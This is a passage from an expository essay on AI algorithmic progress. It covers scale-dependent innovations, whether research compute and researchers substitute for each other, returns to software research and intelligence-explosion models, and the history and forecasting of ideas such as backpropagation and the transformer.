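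Data also produced sizeable gains in larger runs. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia's results for models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. These runs used about 5,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest. Models trained on Nvidia's dataset, which combines filtered web pages with versions rewritten by a language model, scored 3 points higher on average than models trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than those trained on another filtered dataset. In models of the same size, Canon layers added 0.8 points on a similar set of benchmarks.

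The evidence for data and the evidence for scale dependence are more compatible than they appear. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest change in the other study. The two studies agree that, over the period both cover, newer model designs made small models only a few times more efficient. Patel and Han also note that much work on model design made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. A comparison at a fixed, small budget does not measure this benefit. Counting operations also misses some gains in speed. In Sanderson and colleagues' test, FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes but left the compute-equivalent gain at 1.

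In early 2026, the public project nanochat matched GPT-2 for $73, about 1/600 of the original cost in 2019. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to engineering for specific hardware. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that better algorithms need not account for the whole fall in cost.

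None of these experiments covers post-training, the source of many recent gains. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, depends strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed before it can be rewarded. Nobody has yet measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year before its 2026 essay with little growth in training compute. Old innovations whose advantage grows with compute cannot easily explain that improvement, so Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

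## Whether finding better algorithms needs more compute

The calculations so far multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency as if the two were independent. But researchers find out whether an idea works by training models with it, and that takes compute. If new algorithms depend on large experiments, some of the growth in efficiency is a delayed result of the growth in compute, and efficiency will grow more slowly when compute does. If small experiments are enough, algorithms could keep improving on the hardware that already exists.

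### The compute behind known innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 methods used in the main training runs of two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, Barnett added up the compute of the experiments in the paper that introduced it. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, less than a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

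Nine of the methods needed almost no compute, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test is enough to check them. Some still required a lot of hardware. For example, developing ZeRO, a way of spreading training over many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

About half of the 36 methods would have fitted within the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have fitted within a limit of eight H100s. Among the methods with measurable experiments, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper but more slowly than frontier training runs grew. Researchers with more chips tend to run larger experiments whether or not they need to, so the compute an innovation required may have grown less than 2.5-fold a year.

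These figures leave out failed experiments and the later, larger runs that showed a method still worked at scale. They also count every method equally, however much it helped. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is a partial exception, because it helped a lot at scale even though its first experiments used little compute.

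Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

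OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t*. The final training run for GPT-5 was smaller than the one for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 probably used more compute in total, including experiments. Companies probably wouldn't spend this much if experiments were unimportant. The budgets don't show how much slower progress would be with half the compute, or whether more researchers could make up for the difference.

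### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists describe such a trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard one in which research compute K and labour L produce research effort R:

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily one input can stand in for the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes: a large team that plans its experiments carefully can do without some of the compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, research effort grows as follows:

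| σ | 100 times the researchers | A million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30-fold | 250,000-fold |
| 1 (borderline) | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |

The last column matters because AI could greatly expand the research workforce. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. If a researcher's daily work takes 500,000 tokens, that is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million because the number of tokens per task is uncertain. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

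Software progress could accelerate greatly for a time even if compute and research labor are complements. The online essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs bought 2.6% more compute per employee for each 1% fall in its relative price. This gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

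The result reverses if the relevant input is the number of experiments the size of a frontier training run. Frontier runs grew faster than chips became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the labs didn't shift their spending towards staff. The estimate of σ is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-size experiments. Better algorithms don't relax this limit, because they make the experiments and the frontier run cheaper by the same proportion. The limit would relax if researchers learned to predict large-scale results from ever smaller experiments.

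Neither estimate is solid, so the evidence doesn't settle whether compute and researchers are substitutes or complements. There are only 27 observations, one per lab and year, and a different way of pricing compute lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI suggest that it cost about nine times as much as the final runs. A constant error would not matter, because the estimate depends only on changes over time. But the assumption also holds constant the number of frontier-size experiments a lab can run, which the second version is supposed to track, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its result could be badly wrong.

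### Returns to software research

The other important quantity is how much efficiency the research effort produces. Returns to software research, written r, are defined as

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If research input and efficiency both grow steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Suppose AI systems take over all the research and the hardware stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest ideas have already been found, so the next doubling takes more work. If r is 1, the larger workforce offsets the greater difficulty and progress continues at the same pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, which people call a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

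In the model that Chan and colleagues use, efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β)·R^λ, where R is research effort. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and λ measures how well research effort turns into discoveries. With full automation and no compute bottleneck, R is proportional to A, so the proportional growth rate of A varies as A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises as A increases if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages from three fields of AI. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress after about 17 months is ten times as fast as at the start.

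Those averages come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses the number of published papers as a measure of research input. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.2. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.1 and 0.38 to 2.7, both include 1.

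Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs. OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because it takes about two thirds of the research budget. With efficiency growing 3-fold a year, r comes to 0.96. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates r at about 1 from similar figures.

All these values assume that a lack of compute never holds the AI researchers back. In the borderline case of σ = 1, only labour's share of the research input grows, so r falls by two thirds:

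| Basis | r | r with research compute fixed (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers, three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| OpenAI's inputs, efficiency growing 3-fold a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's inputs, efficiency growing 10-fold a year | 2.0 | 0.67 |

The last row uses Epoch AI's broader estimate of software progress. It shows how much r depends on a growth rate that nobody knows to within a factor of three. The case for an explosion depends even more on σ, since every central estimate in the right-hand column is below 1.

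The research inputs are uncertain too. The residual connection, an important design feature of language models, came from computer vision, and papers on language don't count that work. Figures from one company leave out academic research, whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r. The estimates also measure output by training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a finished model.

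Economists developed this kind of model for economies that grow a few percent a year. The model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some discoveries must come in sequence and a frontier training run can take three months or more. Whatever r is today, it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

### Does scale dependence inflate r?

Labs trained ever larger models over the period these estimates cover, which raised the gains from scale-dependent innovations. During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay almost constant and that part of the gain would disappear. Chan and colleagues therefore expect scale dependence to bias r upwards.

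In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the objection but argues that the effect is small. The bias depends on how much compute grows between when a method is discovered and when its benefit is measured. If a study measures a 2020 method's benefit at 2025's scale, its estimate includes five years of growth in compute. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with the previous one, so their estimates would include only a few months or a year of growth.

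Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and newer methods in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the bias, it should train a model with the 2026 methods and only 2025's compute, 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain that matters for an explosion is 2.5-fold.

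Even this modest difference could decide the outcome, because 2.5-fold is about a quarter less growth than 3.3-fold on a logarithmic scale, enough to lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9. Measurements of the transformer suggest that a bias of this size is realistic. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew about 2.1-fold for each tenfold increase in compute, so tripling compute would inflate the measured gain about 1.4-fold, close to the 1.3-fold in Davidson's example. Few innovations depend on scale that strongly, so the bias should usually be smaller.

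Davidson's reply applies to measurements inside companies, but the published values of r rely on long-run trends in released models, where the bias may be larger. If new methods contributed only a factor of 1.7 a year, as in the earlier example that removed the transformer's growing lead, r calculated from OpenAI's inputs would be below 0.5. Companies could settle much of this by publishing how their new methods perform at the previous year's compute, as Davidson asks.

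*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers another reply, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute were fixed, people or AI systems would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. No one knows how many such methods exist.

### What AI already contributes to research

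Anthropic reports that by May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code, up from a few percent at the start of 2025. By August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. But more code does not mean proportionally more discoveries. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

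Choosing experiments well may matter more than writing code, because it saves compute. The project *TastyBench* describes this skill, often called research taste, as a multiplier on compute. Favaro and Clark of Anthropic compared Claude models with human researchers at making AI research decisions. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. If the advantage holds in frontier research, AI can partly make up for a shortage of compute by choosing better experiments, even when it cannot replace them.

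Models have done less well at judging research proposals. Anthropic built a test called *TASTE* from 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. Human researchers agree with the preferred answers an estimated 77% of the time. Models did worse, according to an online post about the test. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models could not. Results on AI safety proposals may also be weak evidence about the search for more efficient algorithms.

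AI agents also run out of useful ideas sooner than people do. METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, a task where each 1% gain takes human contributors roughly $2,500 of labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* follows the loop from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to research, to judge whether all this is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. With r at about 1, each additional point on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index would have to raise research effort by 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, after the index had risen 16 points since early 2025. That works out at 9% a point, short of the 15% needed, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

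Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses the same model and concludes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap between 9% and 15% is much smaller, but it relies on the engineers' own estimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4-fold to 2-fold. Spread over the same 16 points, that is 2% to 4% a point, which leaves the loop about 3 to 7 times too weak. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The productivity gains are also rising, so even if the loop was too weak on average over the past two years, it may not remain too weak.

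### Consequences for dating algorithmic advances

If research needs growing amounts of compute, a hardware slowdown delays AGI by slowing both the growth of training compute and algorithmic progress. Suppose OpenAI's compute grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 3.7-fold, while its staff kept growing 2.3-fold. With r at 0.96, efficiency growth would eventually fall from 3-fold to about 1.7-fold a year. If training compute also grew 1.5-fold a year, closing a thousandfold gap in effective compute at these rates would take 7.4 years. A forecaster who left efficiency growth at 3-fold would expect it to take 4.6 years.

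Automated research could bring advances much sooner. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, efficiency doubles nine times in 17 months, rather than the 40 months this would take at the initial pace. Past annual rates of progress would then be a poor guide to when advances will arrive, and forecasters would do better to estimate how much research effort an advance requires.

Both calculations concern the average pace of many improvements. A new building block might need little compute for its first experiment, as the transformer did, so a forecast of compute is little help in predicting when someone will think of it. The forecast is more useful for estimating when researchers could have enough compute to test the idea at frontier scale.

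## When past AI ideas appeared and when their value was recognised

Most of the main ideas behind today's AI systems have several possible dates: when someone first described the idea, when someone first made it work, and when most researchers accepted it. These dates are often decades apart.

| Building block | Idea | First working result | General recognition | What probably closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
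| Backpropagation | 1960–1970 | 1974 | 1986 | Smooth artificial neurons, faster computers, an influential paper |
| Convolutional network | 1979 | 1989 | 2012 | Graphics chips and a large labelled dataset |
| LSTM | 1991 | 1997 | about 2015 | Cheaper computing and more data |
| Transformer | 1991 or 2017 | 2017 | 2018–2020 | A design that suits modern chips, trained at scale |
| Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning | about 2022 | 2024 or earlier | 2024–2025 | Stronger language models to start from |

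### Backpropagation

Training a network with several layers requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Backpropagation does this for every parameter in a single pass, starting from the error and working backwards through the layers using the chain rule of calculus. Changing one parameter at a time and rerunning the network would take a million runs for a million parameters.

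Control theorists had most of the mathematics of backpropagation by the early 1960s. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), a survey by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, the first explicit and efficient version was apparently in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations. The thesis was in Finnish, and hardly anyone cited it before the 2010s.

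Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation* reconstructs what happened next from recorded interviews. Paul Werbos worked out the method for neural networks around 1971, as a doctoral student at Harvard. His thesis committee first doubted that it would work and later called it too simple for a doctorate. Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher, declined to support him because biologists treated a neuron as either on or off, while backpropagation needs neurons whose output varies smoothly. Werbos got his doctorate in 1974 by using the method for political forecasting, but didn't manage to publish it for neural networks until around 1982.

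That year David Rumelhart reinvented the method without knowing about Werbos. Geoffrey Hinton told Rumelhart why he thought it wouldn't work, tried it anyway and lost interest. He came back to it after more than a year of trying to improve a rival method. In his first test he looked at the network's internal weights, didn't see the pattern he expected and decided that backpropagation had failed, but then noticed that the error was zero. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made the method popular. By then, computers were 10,000 times faster per dollar than in the 1960s, according to *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, also by Schmidhuber.

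Accounts still differ on when backpropagation was invented. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates it to 1963, with reinventions in 1976 and 1988. *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (Cai and Yuan, 2020) reports that Hinton denies inventing it. It dates the mathematics to the early 1960s, the first computer version to 1970, and general use in neural networks to 1986. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024) adds a related method that Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1967. Liu distinguishes being first from having influence, and on that view Linnainmaa was first but had no influence on neural networks, Rumelhart had influence but was not first, and Werbos deserves credit for both.

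### Networks for images, speech and text

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, so it can recognise a shape wherever the shape appears. Kunihiko Fukushima created the first multilayer version in 1979, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. Most researchers accepted the approach only after AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition. AlexNet's developers had graphics chips (GPUs) and more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had in 1989.

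The LSTM grew out of Sepp Hochreiter's diploma thesis of June 1991, which explained that networks that read long sequences are hard to train because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the steps. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.9, about 1/38,000 of it remains after 100 steps. Hochreiter proposed connections with a weight of exactly 1, which preserve the signal. He and Schmidhuber used this idea in the LSTM, published in 1997. Google adopted LSTMs for speech recognition around 2015, and ICLR's *Invited Talk # 1* (2026), a biography of Schmidhuber, credits his laboratory's networks with better speech recognition on over 2 billion Android phones.

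The residual connection, a closely related idea, carries a signal past a layer unchanged. Liu finds one in a figure in Frank Rosenblatt's 1962 book on early neural networks. The idea spread through computer vision only after two 2015 papers, on Highway Networks in May and ResNet in December.

The transformer's origin is more disputed. In *Munich 1991*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that Schmidhuber's group published nearly every core building block of modern AI within a few months of 1991. One of the group's reports described a network that learns to compute the weight changes of a second network. In 2021, Schmidhuber and two colleagues showed that a version of this method is mathematically equivalent to a simplified form of the transformer's attention mechanism.

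akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, accepts the equivalence but points out how much the 2017 transformer paper added, including several attention mechanisms working in parallel, a training recipe and calculations that suited the available chips. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in the earlier date. For a forecaster, 2017 is more useful, because nobody could have built a modern language model from the 1991 report alone.

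Reasoning models have the shortest history. By 2022, researchers had published methods for training a language model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to correct answers. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training recipe with its R1 model in January 2025. The method probably could not work until language models could already find some of the right answers.

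### How long ideas waited for data and hardware

Wissner-Gross (2016), in Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compared the age of the main algorithm and the main dataset behind six well-known advances:

| Advance | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
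| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show Jeopardy!, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | 18 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross suggests that data, not algorithms, may have held AI back, and that the algorithms for future breakthroughs may already be in the literature.

The sample is too small and selective to establish this. Wissner-Gross chose from the "most publicized" advances and gives no other rule for inclusion. All six are successes, so the list leaves out good datasets that led to no breakthrough and good algorithms that never found a use. The ages also depend on which ancestor counts as the main algorithm. The Atari program used DQN, a variant of the 1992 method Q-learning that DeepMind introduced in 2013. Dating the algorithm from 2013 instead of 1992 lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18 years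 to under 15. Dating convolutional networks from 1979 instead of 1989 raises the average from 18 to almost 20.

A recent dataset also doesn't prove that a lack of data had delayed the result. Google gathered its translation data in the year of the result, but any team that collects data for a particular project will have a recent dataset. Wissner-Gross also suggested that existing algorithms might be enough for machines to pass standardised human exams, but the language models that later passed them used the transformer, which appeared the year after his suggestion.

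Hooker says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, which involves many simple operations that can run at once. The general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s handled instructions largely one at a time, so they were slow at this work. Companies built some chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they could not keep paying for new versions.

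Video games created a mass market for GPUs, which happened to suit neural networks. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker's cases are also selective. She describes the essay as part position paper and part historical review, and most of the ideas in it eventually succeeded. Their success makes it easy to blame hardware for the delay. It is also hard to tell from these cases how many other ideas failed on their merits. Hooker acknowledges that it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

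The value of capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks, is still unknown. They run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on GPUs, so researchers can't easily test how well they would work at large scale. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative to the usual way of generating text, because chip designers now optimise for transformers.

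### Why a missing idea is hard to date

Researchers may not know which part is missing. In the early 1960s, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years trying to train a two-layer network. They knew they needed a way to adjust the first layer, but did not realise that their on-off neurons were the obstacle. A tiny change in a parameter usually has no effect on such a neuron's output, so the gradients that backpropagation relies on are usually zero. Widrow later said that he would have given his eye teeth for backpropagation, and that nobody at the time knew it required smooth neurons.

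John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought that no one could predict when human-level AI would arrive. He had reportedly started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade (Open Philanthropy, 2016). By 1978, according to Guillén Torres in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, he was saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins", two Maxwells, five Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan Projects' worth of funding. In a set of slides, McCarthy (2004) gave his forecast for human-level AI as "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." McCarthy (2007) explained in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the date was unpredictable because most researchers believed AI needed fundamental new ideas.

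McCarthy's caution about dates has held up better than his view of what AI still needed. He thought the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, and in 2004 he rejected both bigger neural networks and a thousandfold increase in computer speed as routes to human-level AI. Developers have since increased training compute by far more than a thousandfold, and the resulting networks can do much of what he thought would need a different approach. He was not entirely wrong, because these networks also needed new ideas, including the transformer.

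A new idea has no performance trend before it exists. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do at the time. The table does not include question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, all of which had become prominent by 2025.

Reasoning models were a similar surprise. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached it that July.

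Small experiments can make a good idea look bad. Early tests of backpropagation took over 1,000 steps to converge, and in 1991 Minsky still said it "cannot learn anything difficult". Researchers also expected training to get stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the network worse even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Liu notes that in large networks these local minima are almost as good as the best solution, but nobody could have seen this without cheap computing and plenty of data. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grows with compute, so the first experiments with it could not show how valuable it would become.

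Even a sound idea may be impractical until people develop the necessary equipment for other reasons. A forecaster in 1989 would have needed to foresee the market for video-game graphics to predict when convolutional networks would dominate computer vision. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer in 1837 but could not get parts made precisely enough to build it. Electronics made such machines practical a century later, but engineers had to rediscover many of his ideas.

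Secrecy can hide an idea that already works. After his doctorate, Werbos worked for the US Department of Defense and described backpropagation in detail in a report on forecasting conflicts. Officials who disliked the report's conclusions kept it out of the department's document system. A journal published a related paper in 1978 but cut the appendix explaining the method because of page limits. AI companies now have commercial reasons for secrecy. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it released test results but not the full training method, so outsiders cannot tell how much earlier the method first worked.

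### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a general reason for doubting such forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a critique of theories that claim to predict the course of history:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

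To predict exactly what a future AI discovery will be, a forecaster would have to describe it, which would amount to making the discovery. For example, anyone who specified the transformer in 1990 would have invented it then.

The argument does not rule out all foresight. Popper himself accepted that social scientists can predict some things, such as what will happen to an economy under certain conditions. People can also say what a discovery must achieve without knowing how it will work. In 1979, Rumelhart decided to spend five years working out what neural networks could do. He saw that he needed a way to train more than one layer, and found one by 1982.

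The rate of discovery may also be predictable even if individual discoveries are not, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Sherry and Thompson traced families of algorithms that had 163 improvements in total over roughly eighty years, or about two a year. A forecaster could have used this average without understanding any of the new methods.

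As with the SAT and optimisation solvers, such an average is little help with any particular problem. Erdil similarly argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but that it works badly for tasks that AI can't yet do at all.

### Misjudgements about flight and nuclear energy

Experts in other fields have struggled to predict breakthroughs even when they were close to success. In 1901, Wilbur Wright despondently predicted that powered flight would take a thousand years, though in a 1908 speech he remembered his estimate as fifty years. In October 1903, the New York Times suggested it would take one million to ten million years, reasoning from how long evolution might take to produce a flying bird. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

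The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but did not know of an element that could sustain one. Chemists discovered the fission of uranium in December 1938, and Szilard helped warn the US government about the possibility of an atomic bomb in 1939. Even then, nobody knew how long the engineering would take. The United States tested the first bomb less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

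These stories are memorable because events proved the sceptics wrong so quickly, so they do not show how often experts are too pessimistic. AI researchers have also been too optimistic. In 1966, Seymour Papert proposed that students could build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, but reliable image recognition took almost half a century.

### Hindsight and smooth trends

*AI prediction case study 1*, an essay on the 1956 conference that gave AI its name, argues that people should judge old predictions only by what forecasters could have known at the time. The same standard applies to dating ideas. In 1991, nobody could have known which of that year's technical reports would matter. The link between the Munich report and attention became clear only in 2021, four years after the transformer paper. Historians start with successful methods and trace their ancestors, so they rarely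 mention equally promising reports that led nowhere. This can make it seem as if researchers had overlooked an obvious breakthrough.

In *AI will be simple*, McCarthy predicted that the hardest part of writing a future AI textbook would be explaining why nobody had thought of the answer sooner. He gave the example of Leibniz, who invented binary numbers but not the simplest form of symbolic logic, which Boole developed 150 years later.

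Independent discoveries suggest that the timing of an idea depends on more than individual genius. Rumelhart counted at least three separate inventions of backpropagation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded the Nobel Prize in Physics to Hinton and John Hopfield for work on neural networks, but according to Durham University, Amari had published a mathematical equivalent of Hopfield's 1982 memory network ten years before Hopfield. If several people can reach an idea once the groundwork exists, a forecaster doesn't need to predict what any one of them will do. However, the inventions of backpropagation were spread over about two decades, so the forecaster could still give only a wide range of dates.

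Measured capabilities often improve smoothly even when the ideas behind them are surprising, which is the best evidence that breakthroughs are not wholly unpredictable. For example, METR's time horizons grew fairly steadily from 2019 to 2025, a period in which reasoning models appeared. A forecaster could have extended that trend without foreseeing reasoning models.

AlexNet is a harder test because it was such a clear break with earlier methods. Every earlier ImageNet competitor mislabelled at least 25% of images, while AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that this jump was worth three years of progress at the earlier rate when measured by the error rate itself, four by its logarithm and six by its reciprocal. All three are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a large discontinuity, but the competition had run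 for only two years before AlexNet, so the earlier trend is very uncertain.

A jump of three to six years could still shorten an AI timeline considerably. In the earlier example, a millionfold gap in effective compute would take 5.6 years to close, and one such jump could cut that wait by more than half.

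## Probability models for ideas not yet found

Forecasters who cannot describe a missing idea can still estimate how often ideas of similar importance appear. They can then convert that rate into a probability distribution over discovery dates.

### A constant chance per year

In the simplest model, an undiscovered idea has the same chance of being found every year, however long people have already searched for it. If the rate is λ a year, the probability that the idea is still missing after t years is e^(−λt). At a rate of 0.15 a year, the mean wait is 6.7 years and the median is ln 2/0.15, or 4.6 years. The idea has a 5% chance of appearing within about four months and a 5% chance of taking more than 20 years. The example treats the rate as known, so this wide range comes from luck alone.

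AGI may need more than one new idea. The next table keeps the rate at 0.15 and changes only what is missing:

| What is missing | Median wait (years) | 90% range (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One idea | 4.6 | 0.3 to 20 |
| Three ideas, found in sequence | 18 | 5 to 42 |
| Three ideas, sought in parallel | 11 | 3 to 27 |
| An unknown number of ideas in sequence, three on average | 14 | 1 to 60 |

In the sequential case, researchers can't start looking for the second idea until they have found the first. In the parallel case, each idea has its own 0.15 chance a year from the start, which probably requires about three times as many researchers. If the same researchers divided their time among the missing ideas, the total rate would stay at 0.15 and the wait would be as long as in the sequential case.

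The last row assumes that each discovery has a one-in-three chance of being the final one needed, so the yearly rate of the final discovery is 0.15/3, or 0.05. The average number of ideas needed is still three, but the upper end of the range is 58 times the lower end, compared with 8 times when the forecaster knows how many ideas are needed. The median falls from 18 to 14 years because a single idea may be enough.

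### Rates from mathematical conjectures

Mathematics is convenient for measuring such rates because it is clear when a conjecture was stated and when it was proved or disproved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that conjectures listed on Wikipedia had a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of being settled each year. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled, and estimated a 1% chance each year.

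Both samples leave out most of the conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly, since few of those became famous, but people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it. The number of new conjectures also grew by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, so most conjectures are too recent to show how long the hardest ones take to solve. Hisano and Sornette could not reject the hypothesis that conjectures are solved at a constant rate, but three other distributions fitted about as well.

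They also estimated a 41% chance that someone would solve P versus NP, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation, by 2024. A rate of 1% a year gives that figure for the whole period since Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. But by 2012, 41 years had already passed without a solution. With a constant rate, those years don't affect the chance of a later solution, so the chance for the remaining 12 years was only 11%. Nobody had solved the problem by 2024.

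### Laplace's rule of succession

A long search without success should make forecasters suspect that the rate of discovery is low. A rule derived by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can be used to estimate the chance of success in this situation. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n years without success, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

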